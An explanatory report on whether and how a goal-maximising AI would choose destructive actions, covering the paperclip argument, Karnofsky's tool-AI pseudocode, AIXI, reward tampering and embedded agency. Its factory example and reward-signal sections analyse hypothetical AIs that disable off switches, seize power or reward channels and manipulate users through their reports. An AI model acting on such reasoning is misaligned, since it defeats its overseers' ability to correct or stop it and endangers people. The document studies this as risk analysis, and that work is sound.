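# How a goal-directed AI would come to choose destructive actions, and whether the decision procedure can be specified

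## The demand for a mechanism from goal to destructive action

Some AI researchers and philosophers argue that an advanced AI system could do great harm to people while pursuing an ordinary goal. Their usual example is a company that gives a very capable AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI works out that it could make more if it had more metal, energy and factories, and if nobody could switch it off. It therefore takes what it needs, including things that people need to stay alive, and people die although nobody wanted them dead.

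The goal in this story is easy to write down, since a short program can count paperclips. The trouble lies in "works out" and "therefore", which stand for steps the story doesn't describe. This report uses "decision procedure" to mean the steps by which a system gets from its goal and its information to the action it takes. Critics began to ask for this procedure around 2010.

### Goals, utilities and plans

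A goal is whatever state of affairs a system's choices aim at. To calculate with goals, theorists replace them with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that satisfy the goal better. For the paperclip AI the number could simply be the count of paperclips. Actions rarely have certain outcomes, so the theory ranks them by expected utility, the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

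EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o runs over its possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the system takes the action. These probabilities come from the world model, the part of the system that predicts what would follow from an action. Planning means working out the consequences of several courses of action before taking one. A policy is a mapping from what a system has observed to the action it takes, and a system can have a policy without planning, as a thermostat does. An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps it reach another goal, the way the paperclip AI pursues metal. A destructive action is one that greatly harms people or what they depend on, and that the system takes because it serves its goal, not because anyone ordered the harm.

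An example with invented figures shows how these parts fit together. Suppose the AI can either run its factory as usual, which is certain to yield one million paperclips, or try to seize a city's steel supply. The seizure has a 0.6 probability of success, which would yield ten million paperclips. If it fails, the owners shut the AI down and it makes none. If utility is the number of paperclips, running the factory as usual has an expected utility of one million and attempting the seizure has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 million, or six million, so a system that picks the action with the highest expected utility tries to seize the steel.

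Changing the world model or the utility function can reverse the choice. If the world model puts the chance of success at 0.05, the seizure scores only half a million, so the AI runs the factory as usual. It does the same if the utility function gives 1 for reaching a target of one million paperclips and 0 for missing it, because the usual run then scores 1 and the seizure 0.6. But a target doesn't guarantee restraint. If the usual run reached it with probability 0.99 and some drastic extra precaution raised that to 0.999, the AI would take the precaution. The rule "maximise expected utility" is the same in every case, and it doesn't determine a choice until someone specifies the utility function, the list of options and the world model.

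### What the critics asked for

The early criticism was aimed at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small research organisation that warned of human extinction from AI and asked donors to fund work on preventing it. Alexander Kruel wrote as XiXiDu on LessWrong, the discussion site around the institute. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (2010), he said he could follow much of the reasoning but could not tell whether anything outside it held it up, and he called it a castle in the air. A set of inferences can be consistent and still be fiction, and he argued that each further inference from an unproven premise adds to the evidence needed.

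Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied in the comments that one's probability estimate should account for how hard a claim is to judge, and that suspending judgement is not a realistic policy. He also said that Kruel had misunderstood the structure of the argument. In his view, runaway self-improvement followed from many "disjunctive lines of reasoning", meaning separate arguments of which only one has to hold.

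Ben Goertzel knew the institute from closer up. It had helped to fund his open-source project in artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with the breadth of human intelligence), and he had held the title of its Director of Research. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), an essay of 29 October that the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, also carries, he defined the "Scary Idea" as the claim that building advanced AGI without a design that is provably not dangerous is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end of the human race. He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity. But "I have not yet seen a clear logical argument for the Scary Idea", he wrote, and so he built one himself out of four premises:

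- A mind drawn at random from the space of all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into something with little respect for them.
- A "hard takeoff", in which an AGI improves itself over and over and becomes vastly more intelligent, is fairly likely beyond some level of intelligence, and humans could do little to stop it.
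- A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably friendly design is highly likely to end in a system that does not respect the right of humans to exist.

Goertzel granted that the argument makes sense if one accepts its premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible and the other three much less plausible.

None of the four premises describes how the AGI picks an action, which is the more important gap for this report. They concern what it would value and how powerful it would become. The first premise comes closest to describing a choice, in an aside about a mind willing to reuse human molecules for its own ends. A reader who accepts all four premises still has to supply the step from "does not share our values" to "kills us".

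Three days later Kruel followed up with *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010). He asked the institute to state "concisely and mathematically" its own decision procedure, meaning how it had concluded that friendly AI was the most important cause, and with what numbers. His models were Robin Hanson's estimate for the argument that we live in a simulation and Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok's case for asteroid deflection. His list of uncertainties for the institute to address touches on the AI's choosing in one place, where he asks how likely an unfriendly AI is compared with a friendly one or an "abulic" one, an AI with impaired ability to decide or act.

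A commenter replied that no data existed and that any numbers would be order-of-magnitude guesses, which would only give opponents something to attack. Kruel answered that he wanted formulas with variables that people could fill in with their own values, not probabilities that would survive peer review. In the same thread, Goertzel predicted that such an exercise would produce a probability distribution so broad that it supported neither near-certain doom nor complacency. His prediction seems fair for any formula whose inputs are all intuitions.

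Kruel came closer to asking about the paperclip AI's own procedure in 2012, in an email to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The email, which he then posted online, was about IBM Watson, the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the year before. Kruel asked at what point Watson would become an existential risk, and why, if someone gradually turned it into an AI that improves itself. This is a good question because Watson's engineers knew how it worked, so an answer would have to identify the change that made it dangerous. Kruel also complained that the replies he got were circular. When he said that an AGI need not protect itself without limit, his opponents included unlimited self-protection in their definition of an AGI.

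His longest treatment is *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012), which argues that without a concrete understanding of AGI an abstract analysis "is going to be very shaky". He wrote that maximising expected utility does not imply any particular actions, efficiency or a drive to protect oneself. An AI could make paperclips in any number of ways, and it would not be irrational even to wait for them to form by random fluctuation. He argued that an AI would take over the universe as fast as possible only if someone explicitly designed it to. Similarly, no company would build a question-answering machine that, asked for 1 + 1, spent all available resources checking arithmetic for hidden contradictions. A sensible design would give a good answer in reasonable time and stop.

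This is partly right, since the steel example shows that the rule alone does not determine an action. But once the utility function counts paperclips and the world model is reasonably accurate, the rule excludes many actions. Waiting for random fluctuations scores about zero, while an ordinary run scores a million, so a maximiser would not wait. Kruel's claim that an AI will not care about being switched off unless someone programs it to care is too strong for the same reason. If every future paperclip counts, being switched off means fewer paperclips, so staying on becomes an instrumental goal that nobody had to write in. A different utility function could remove that reason to stay on. The dispute is then about which utility functions, if any, real systems have, and how closely they maximise them.

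Another of Kruel's arguments fits current AI systems poorly. He reasoned that an AI that improves itself must be able to predict what its improved versions will do, so its builders could use the same algorithms to predict the AI, and its plans could not stay hidden. This assumes that the builders wrote the algorithms and can read them. But developers of today's leading systems train large neural networks, and nobody writes out the steps by which a network chooses.

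*Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* also has a formula of its own. Kruel wrote the probability of runaway self-improvement as the probability that five premises all hold together:

P(FOOM) = P(P1 ∧ P2 ∧ P3 ∧ P4 ∧ P5)

"FOOM" was the community's word for a sudden takeoff, and the symbol ∧ means "and". If each of the five premises had a probability of 0.8 and they were independent, the probability that all were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. A later sceptical column in Scientific American made the same complaint about all doomsday scenarios, quoting the engineer Alan Winfield, who had listed a series of ifs in 2014 and concluded that the risk, "while not impossible, is improbable". If the risk is instead "disjunctive", to use Yudkowsky's word, and five independent routes to disaster each have a probability of only 0.2, the probability of disaster by at least one of them is 1 − 0.8⁵, or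 about 0.67. Both calculations are correct, but neither is evidence of how likely disaster is. Which one applies depends on whether disaster requires all the premises to be true, and that seems hard to settle without some account of how the AI chooses.

### Four meanings of "specify the procedure"

Goertzel and Kruel were not asking for the same thing, and much of the argument since then has gone wrong because people answered one request with the reply to another. "Specify the decision procedure" can mean at least the following:

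- Give a mathematical definition of the choice, ignoring what it would cost to compute. The formula for expected utility, together with a rule for the probabilities, is a definition of this kind, and so, less formally, are the few lines of pseudocode that Karnofsky wrote in 2012.
- Give an algorithm that could be run, one that returns an action on a physical computer before the action is due.
- Describe how one existing system chooses, whether or not it resembles any formula.
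- Predict what a system will choose in a way that holds for many different procedures, as a spectator can predict that a chess master will beat a novice without being able to name the moves.

Goertzel's "clear logical argument" would be a prediction across many procedures, because the reasoning he reconstructed is about the vast majority of possible mind architectures. He did not expect to get a convincing argument of this kind. He proposed building early AGI systems, including "artificial toddlers", and studying their ethics by experiment, which would produce descriptions of existing systems. He was sceptical about moving from a definition to an algorithm. He thought that GOLEM, a design of his own, might be a path to provable safety, but it needed far too much computing power to build, and he suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic resources would be fundamentally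 unpredictable to some degree. If he was right about that, we could have a complete definition and still learn little from it about the machines people can make.

Kruel's request of November 2010 fits none of the four, because he wanted the institute's procedure. The Watson question is a request to describe an existing system and follow it through a series of changes. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* demands a concrete understanding of AGI, which is closest to a demand for a runnable algorithm. A mathematical definition would not have satisfied Kruel, because he wrote that the best theories of intelligence are highly abstract and that their relation to real general intelligence is often wildly speculative. In his paperclip argument, he attacks prediction across many procedures by trying to show that maximisers as a class have no typical behaviour.

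### When a missing mechanism counts against a risk

Whether it is reasonable to demand a mechanism depends largely on the claim being made. Goertzel distinguished showing that something frightening is possible from arguing that it is likely. Someone who says only that an AI might choose a destructive action needs to describe very little of the mechanism, because it is enough that nothing known rules the action out. Someone who says that almost any AGI would choose one is making a claim about nearly all decision procedures, and needs either a mechanism that they share or a reason why their differences do not matter.

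One reply is that with stakes this high, a small probability is enough. A commenter under *What I would like the SIAI to publish* estimated that a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone is morally equivalent to killing 6.5 million people for certain. Another responded that if switching the AI on also had a 0.2 per cent chance of saving all of humanity, the same arithmetic would make it wrong to leave it off. Without a mechanism, either figure can be changed freely, because nobody has said what observation would raise or lower it. A mechanism would also show where to intervene. In the steel example, an engineer who knows that the choice depends on the absence of a target in the utility function can work on that.

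A missing mechanism matters less when there is a track record. Doctors accepted that smoking causes lung cancer based on population studies, long before anyone could trace the steps inside a cell. In 2010 no such record existed for AI systems that could act on their own, so the critics were entitled to demand more of the theory than they would be today. A missing mechanism also matters less when the outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it, as in the chess example.

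The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen has offered a more principled defence of vagueness. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he described three "persuasion paradoxes", reasons why strong evidence about this risk is hard to present whether or not the risk is real. First, the best argument for the risk would be a detailed, convincing pathway to extinction, but publishing working instructions for a cheap doomsday device would create the danger. Second, any sufficiently strong argument would probably change what people do and so avert the outcome it predicts. If someone had shown convincingly around 1940 that nuclear weapons would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build them. Third, a pathway that humans can describe in detail does not, by definition, need superhuman intelligence, so it cannot show what a superhuman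 system would come up with. Nielsen allowed that this last barrier is not total, since such a system would still have to obey the laws of physics.

Nielsen had heard an AI investor complain that "doomers" never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong. He sympathised, but thought the vagueness should be preserved. For meteor strikes or natural pandemics, he wrote, the lack of a concrete scenario is a reasonable argument against the risk. With AI, there are good reasons to withhold a scenario, so its absence is weaker evidence against the risk. Nielsen believes the risk is real, but he did not treat this as an argument for it, and he judged the current arguments on both sides to be not very good.

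Bayes' rule shows how far the defence reaches. The odds that a risk is real, after one notices that nobody has published a detailed scenario, are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

P(no scenario | risk real) / P(no scenario | risk not real)

If responsible people would keep quiet in either case, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and their silence barely changes the odds. A good reason for the missing evidence keeps its absence from counting against the claim, but doesn't make the claim more likely.

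The excuse also covers less than it first appears to. Nielsen wants to keep the means of destruction vague, such as the recipe for a weapon, but the critics' question about paperclips was how a system would come to choose destruction. One can explain why a system would prefer seizing a city's steel to running its factory without explaining how to seize steel. A runnable algorithm may be an exception, because an algorithm that chose well across every kind of problem would itself be a design for an AGI, and some people would rather nobody published that. These concerns don't apply to a mathematical definition, which requires neither a weapon nor working code, and theorists had published one years before Goertzel wrote his essay.

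## A full specification when computing power is unlimited

If computing costs nothing, the outline of a decision procedure fits into eight lines. Holden Karnofsky wrote one on 18 May 2011, in an email to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to build Skype and who put the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) later published the exchange. Karnofsky wanted to show that a very capable AI could work like Google Maps, which recommends a route and leaves the driving to people, so his program ends by reporting a plan. With shorter names, and a starting value that he left out, it goes like this:

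```
U = utility function built from the request
best = minus infinity
for each a in the list of actions:
    outcome = predict(a, data)
    if U(outcome) > best:
        best = U(outcome)
        choice = a
report(choice)
```

The first line turns a request, such as "Make paperclips", into a utility function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky assumed that the program would understand what a speaker wants about as well as a person does. No later line checks the utility function against the request. The second line starts the search with a best score lower than any real score.

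The loop then evaluates the possible actions one at a time. Karnofsky treated the list of actions and the data as fixed, and he imagined more data than any human could process. The function `predict` is the world model, and in his version it returns a single outcome for each action. If outcomes are uncertain, it has to return all of them with their probabilities, and the program has to compare expected utilities. The rest of the loop updates `choice` whenever an action scores higher than the previous best, so `choice` ends up storing the highest-scoring action. Replacing `report` with `execute` would turn the adviser into a system that acts.

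Karnofsky thought that only `predict` had to do anything that existing people and computers couldn't. Tallinn answered a week later that this was the function that worried him. In June he called it "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it. He reasoned that because they had defined the program as an AGI, whatever makes an AGI hard to build or dangerous had to be somewhere inside `predict`.

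He was thinking mainly of side effects. In an earlier email he had asked what such a program would do with a very hard question, such as whether P = NP (an open problem about what computers can solve quickly), and what would stop it from doing damage while it worked. Karnofsky replied that prediction is only calculation, and that people also estimate what an action would lead to without performing it. With unlimited computing power Karnofsky is right, because a function that can already run all the steps it needs gains nothing by acquiring more hardware. But unlimited computing power doesn't supply the rule for getting from data to predictions. Somebody has to specify that rule, and Karnofsky's program only names it.

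Yudkowsky, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), listed four components whose workings Karnofsky had not described: one that understands what the user wants, a world model, a planner that finds a good action without trying every one, and one that explains the result to the user. Unlimited computing power makes the planner unnecessary, since the loop can try every action, but the other three still have to be described.

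### The factory example

Even with `predict` left blank, we can see how the program chooses by filling in the function's outputs by hand. Suppose an AI runs a paperclip factory, its utility is the number of paperclips, and its list contains three plans. The figures for these plans are invented.

| Plan | Predicted result | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| A: run the factory | 1,000,000 with probability 0.9; 500,000 if the owners shut it down midway | 950,000 |
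| B: disable the off switch, then run the factory | 990,000 for certain | 990,000 |
| C: seize the region's power supply | 10,000,000 with probability p; otherwise nothing | 10,000,000 × p |

Plan B gives up a little production to remove the risk of a shutdown, and it yields 40,000 more paperclips than plan A. If the owners shut the factory down with probability s, plan A yields an expected 1,000,000 − 500,000 × s paperclips, so plan B's 990,000 is better once s exceeds only 0.02.

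The program chooses plan C when 10,000,000 × p is more than 990,000, or p exceeds 0.099. Below that, it chooses plan B. At p = 0.1 it chooses the seizure, even though the seizure fails nine times out of ten and then leaves the factory with nothing.

A designer could leave plans B and C off the list, and then the program would choose A. If the designer left out only B, the program would choose C whenever p is at least 0.095. But an AI working through a computer doesn't have a list of named plans. Its actions are messages and commands, and its plans are long sequences of them. Disabling the off switch might consist of a maintenance order, a change to a schedule and a cancelled delivery, each of which the AI also needs to run the factory normally. To exclude plan B, the designer would need a test that detects it in a stream of ordinary messages.

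The designer could also define utility as the number of paperclips minus a penalty for harm. Any penalty above 40,000 for disabling the off switch makes plan A better than plan B. The penalty needed to make A better than plan C depends on p, the probability that the seizure succeeds. It must exceed 4,050,000 at p = 0.5 and 8,050,000 at p = 0.9. A penalty that restrains a weak AI may therefore be too small for a capable one. An infinite penalty would avoid this problem, but it would also rule out every action with any chance of causing harm, which probably includes running a factory. A penalty of any size works only if the world model predicts the harm and the utility function counts it as harm.

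### AIXI

A rule that could fill the gap in `predict` already existed when Karnofsky wrote. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had introduced it in 2000 as part of AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that learns about an unknown environment and acts in it. The version here follows Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, with simpler notation. The agent and its environment take turns. At each step the agent sends out an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. AIXI takes the action a with the highest value Q(h, a), where

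Q(h, a) = Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) × [γ × r + max Q(h′, a′)]

- h is the history, everything the agent has done and received so far.
- e runs over the percepts that might come next, and r is the reward contained in e.
- ξ(e | h, a) (ξ is the Greek letter xi) is the probability of receiving e after history h and action a.
- γ is a discount weight, which sets how much a reward at this step counts compared with rewards at other steps. The weights for all steps add up to a finite number.
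- h′ is the history extended by a and e, and a′ is the next action. "max" means that the agent assumes it will choose the best a′ when the time comes.

So the value of an action is the reward it will probably bring now plus the value of the best that can follow, and the same calculation repeats inside itself to the end of the agent's lifetime. The probabilities come from a further formula:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all programs p for which T(p, a₁…aₜ) begins with e₁…eₜ

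T is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. It takes a program p and the agent's actions as input and prints percepts, so each program is a complete hypothesis about how the environment responds. The length of p in bits is |p|. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. The sum excludes programs that would have printed anything other than what the agent received. The probability of the next percept is the total weight of the programs that fit the history and then print that percept, divided by the total weight of all programs that fit the history.

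Suppose only two programs still fit what AIXI has observed. One is 10 bits long and gives reward 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The other is 12 bits long and gives the opposite rewards. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−12), a ratio of four to one, so AIXI assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If only the next reward counts, going left has an expected reward of 0.8 and going right 0.2, so AIXI goes left. If the reward is 0, AIXI rules out the shorter program permanently.

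No physical computer could carry out this calculation, however fast. The sum runs over infinitely many programs, and some of them run for ever without printing the next percept. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs. As a computer runs more programs for longer, its estimate of the sum will rise towards the true value, but it can't in general determine how close the estimate is. "Unlimited computing power" therefore has to mean the power to finish an infinite calculation. AIXI is a mathematical definition of the choice, and one can reason about what it would do without being able to run it. Researchers have built approximations, but these are cases of planning under limited computing power.

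### How the choice depends on the prior

The definition does not specify the machine T. A program that is short on one universal machine may be long on another, just as program length varies between programming languages. The choice of T therefore determines the prior, which is the weight each hypothesis has before any evidence. This choice hardly matters for pure prediction, because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter showed that it can matter enormously for an agent that acts.

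For an agent with a lifetime of m steps, it is possible to build a machine on which every program starts with m extra bits. The machine uses those bits to scramble the agent's actions before the environment receives them. All scramblings have equal weight, so the predicted rewards are the same whatever the agent does. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

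Their other construction, the dogmatic prior, is more instructive. Take any policy π that a computer could follow. Now imagine an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives reward 0 for ever after the first departure from it. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell. They defined a new mixture

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. While the agent follows π, both parts predict the same percepts, so no evidence can shift weight from one to the other. With ε = 0.01, the agent stays about 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to hell. Leaving π can then be worth at most 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1, so AIXI sticks to π for as long as it expects π to bring more than 0.01. It never finds out that hell doesn't exist, because it never takes the step that would show this.

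An AIXI with this prior follows π, whether π is "follow the operating manual", in which case it never touches the off switch, or "seize the power supply". Leike and Hutter proved that for any policy, some version of AIXI with a finite lifetime would follow it. The theorem supports Kruel's claim that maximisers as a class have no typical behaviour, if the class includes maximisers with every possible prior.

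But these priors are artificial. Leike and Hutter describe them as unlucky or adversarial choices, and they concede that the machine with the scrambled actions is unnatural, since it has no program as short as m bits. An engineer would not knowingly build an AI that is almost certain of hell. Still, there is no principled way to say which priors are reasonable, so a claim about what AIXI would do is incomplete unless it specifies the machine. Exploration helps somewhat. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true, which would sometimes lead it to test the threat of hell. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior under which AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, takes no action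 at all.

### Reward signals and paperclips

The formula for Q adds up only r, a number that arrives with each percept, and doesn't refer to paperclips. AIXI's owners could connect r to a paperclip counter, and for a while AIXI would make paperclips. But that history would fit the hypothesis that reward follows the number of paperclips and the hypothesis that it follows the signal on the counter's wire equally well. Once AIXI can reach the wire, the two hypotheses predict different rewards for tampering with it, and AIXI chooses whichever action brings the larger r. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who reads the equations, and not only the English around them, can see that AIXI would try to take control of its reward channel. He also wrote that Hutter came to agree, after some discussion with people from the institute, that AIXI would kill its users and seize the reward button.

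To make AIXI pursue paperclips, one would have to replace r with a function that examines the state of the world and counts the paperclips in it. This is difficult because AIXI's world model is a weighted collection of programs, and two programs can reproduce the same percepts while representing the factory quite differently. One might keep a list of objects with "paperclip" as a type, while another might track only atoms, so that somebody has to define which patterns of atoms are paperclips. A counting rule written for the list of objects can't be applied to atoms. As evidence shifts weight from the first program to the second, the goal becomes meaningless unless something translates it into terms of atoms.

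In 2011 Peter de Blanc called this problem an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing. He looked for mappings between the states of an agent's old model and those of its new one, so that the agent could transfer its utilities to the new model. Bill Hibbard's "model-based utility functions" of 2012 address the reward channel directly. His agent first learns a model of its environment and then computes utility from the state of that model, so it gains nothing by feeding its own sensors false numbers. Someone must still specify which parts of the learned model represent paperclips. If all this succeeded, the result would be the AI of the factory example, which disables its off switch because its utility depends on the actual number of paperclips.

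Reward-driven agents can become destructive for a different reason, which Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne described in AI Magazine in 2022 and summarised in The Conversation. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera films the display, and an agent receives the filmed number as its reward. Two hypotheses fit all the agent's experience: its reward equals the number on the box, or the number the camera records. The agent can test them with a simple experiment. It puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera, finds that its reward matches the paper, and from then on works to control what the camera records.

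The agent's goal is for the camera to see a 1 for ever, and it could always do more to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people. The gain may be tiny, as with the drastic precaution that made a paperclip target slightly safer, but no other use of the available energy would advance the goal at all, so the agent keeps building more protection. This is dangerous because people need the same energy to live.

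Cohen, Hutter and Osborne present this as a conclusion from assumptions, each of which they consider plausible:

- The agent plans over the long term and is good at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
- It has no strong built-in conviction that reward comes from the box and not from the camera.
- It acts rationally under uncertainty, and so tests the hypotheses when a test risks little reward.
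- It is able to interfere with its own feedback.
- An agent can gain enough power to take the energy, and a sufficiently advanced one would beat humans in a contest for it.

The conclusion holds only if every assumption does. For example, an agent that counts only the next hour's rewards has little reason to build a fortress, and one with a strong enough conviction about the box would never run the experiment. The dogmatic prior is an extreme case of such a conviction. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne invite researchers to design advanced agents that break one of the assumptions, and suggest that governments might ban systems that use extensive computation for long-term planning in environments that include people.

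### Stopping at the report

Karnofsky's own program would do none of this, because its last line only prints a plan. In 2012 he based a general criticism of the Singularity Institute on that difference. He distinguished an agent, which calculates the best action and carries it out, from a tool, which makes the same calculation and then explains the result to its user. In the factory, a tool would print plan B or plan C, and the owners would presumably reject it. He argued that almost all existing software keeps calculating separate from acting, so people should expect an AGI to do the same. But he also told Tallinn that such an AGI would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted.

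Tallinn replied that anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best next step and carries it out. His example was a loop that queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a program was probably, though not definitely, easy. Tallinn saw a less than 10 per cent chance that the first AGI would be a tool, have no side effects and never be used to create another kind of AGI, because too many conditions had to hold together. Kruel also multiplied the probabilities of conditions that must all hold, but used the method to argue against the institute.

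Yudkowsky's reply concentrated on `report`. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. A plan for a new protein might be just as impossible for people to check. The designers would then be tempted to add "the user must understand the plan" to the utility function, and the program would start selecting plans partly for their effect on the user's mind. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

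Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools versus agents* that the plans with the highest scores will be ones that people don't want to stop until it is too late, because a plan that people abandon halfway achieves nothing. In his view, designers must get the criteria for a good summary exactly right, just as they must with an agent's utility function.

Armstrong's conclusion depends on what the program scores. Karnofsky's loop scores each action on the assumption that someone carries it out, and it writes the report only after the loop ends, so nothing in the program selects a report for being persuasive. A program that scored possible reports by what would happen after the user read them would select persuasive ones. Armstrong's argument applies to that program and much less to Karnofsky's. (Defining "if someone did this" is a separate difficulty when the AI is part of the world it predicts.) Even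 so, a tool protects its users only as far as they can understand its plans, and the plans worth asking for are often ones that nobody could have worked out without it.

The essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that people would settle for tools anyway. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that if a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast, so competitors will remove the supervisor. Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because choosing which data to look at, which experiment to run and how long to compute are themselves actions. Unlimited computing power would remove the advantage of choosing how long to compute, but an agent could still learn from experiments that a tool can only recommend.

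### A predictor without a score

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the available observations and weights them by probability. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. In terms of Karnofsky's program, the Scientist AI keeps `predict` but removes the utility function and the search for the best action.

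Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires all of intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goal-directedness, which they describe as preferring one outcome to another. Their training objective has a single best solution, the correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effects. They acknowledge that real training only approximates that solution. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that sways voters, they would ask the AI about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence.

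They also concede Tallinn's point about the master program, that a user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to reach some goal and have other software carry out the answers. As a defence, they would use the predictor as a guardrail that checks the actions another AI proposes. In the factory, it would estimate the probability that disabling the off switch leads to serious harm and block the plan if that probability exceeded a threshold. People still have to choose the threshold and define harm.

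In July 2026 Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, released a formal safety argument for such a predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that the predictor can honestly forecast what agents do without being an agent itself, but states that its safety guarantees don't prevent someone from using the predictor as part of an agentic system. Bengio told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that people are demanding and building agents with goals, and that in the short term a predictor could improve the guardrails companies already place around them.

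### An AI that knows what its makers meant

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, objects to the idea that a brilliant AI would take its goal so literally. His example is an AI with the goal of making people happy that decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. He argues that an AI clever enough to be unstoppable would also be clever enough to see that its makers did not mean this. It would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it has had to cut its searches short. If its makers protested, it would therefore have good reason to suspect a mistake. To carry on regardless, it would have to treat its own conclusions as infallible, an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

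The usual reply is that the step which picks the action depends only on the score. In Karnofsky's program, knowledge about the makers belongs in `predict`. A good world model will correctly predict that plan B would horrify the factory's owners. That prediction affects the choice only through the number of paperclips, and since the owners would try to switch the AI off, it counts in favour of disabling the off switch first. The sources of error on Loosemore's list make the AI less sure what will happen, and expected utility already accounts for them through the probabilities. But the program can't detect a mistake in its utility function, because it has no other standard to check the function against.

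Loosemore anticipated part of this. He proposed "checking code" that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such code an extremely good idea but warned that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that must check before acting would do the rewiring first. In a longer version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he accused Yudkowsky of assuming, without saying so, that efficiency overrides every other instruction.

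Yudkowsky and Loosemore seem to have had different programs in mind. If approval is a term in the score, a plan that rewires people to approve can score very well, as Yudkowsky feared. If a separate line of code discards any action the programmers reject, it also discards the rewiring, and Loosemore is right. But the programmers have to include that line, and it has to recognise a forbidden plan among ordinary messages, which is the same difficulty as with the list of options.

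Loosemore also claims that a badly designed AI would notice the flaw and repair itself, but this doesn't follow for a maximiser. The loop would score rewriting its own code like any other action. A repaired version of the factory AI would leave the off switch alone and make an expected 950,000 paperclips, compared with 990,000 for the unrepaired version, so the program would keep the flaw.

His objection is stronger against the assumption that an advanced AI must contain a separate scoring step. He contrasted logic-based designs, which have an explicit utility function, with systems in which many weak constraints together settle a decision and no single number determines it. He wrote that no logic-based system had come anywhere near general intelligence, whereas the world's roughly seven billion people were all systems of the second kind. Today's neural networks are more like the second kind,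 so anyone who replies that "the scoring step consults only the score" needs evidence that these networks have such a step.

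## Choosing when the agent is part of the world it predicts

Karnofsky's program predicts an outcome for every action on its list, and AIXI's formula does the same with probabilities. But an AI running on a factory computer will take only one of those actions, so it can't observe what the others would lead to. People usually work this out by imagining a world that is the same except for the action. But if the AI is a physical part of the world, its action follows from its code and circuits, so a world with a different action must also differ somewhere else. The line `outcome = predict(a, data)` has no definite meaning until someone specifies where that other difference is.

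### Inside and outside the game

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain the difficulty. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can alter it. AIXI is an agent of this kind.

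Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, and her choice is a fact about that world. Because she is smaller than the world, she can't store an exact model of it, and the true description of it is not among the hypotheses she can consider. She is made of the same material as everything else, so the world can damage her and she can rebuild herself. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy embedded, and any AI running on a physical computer is embedded too.

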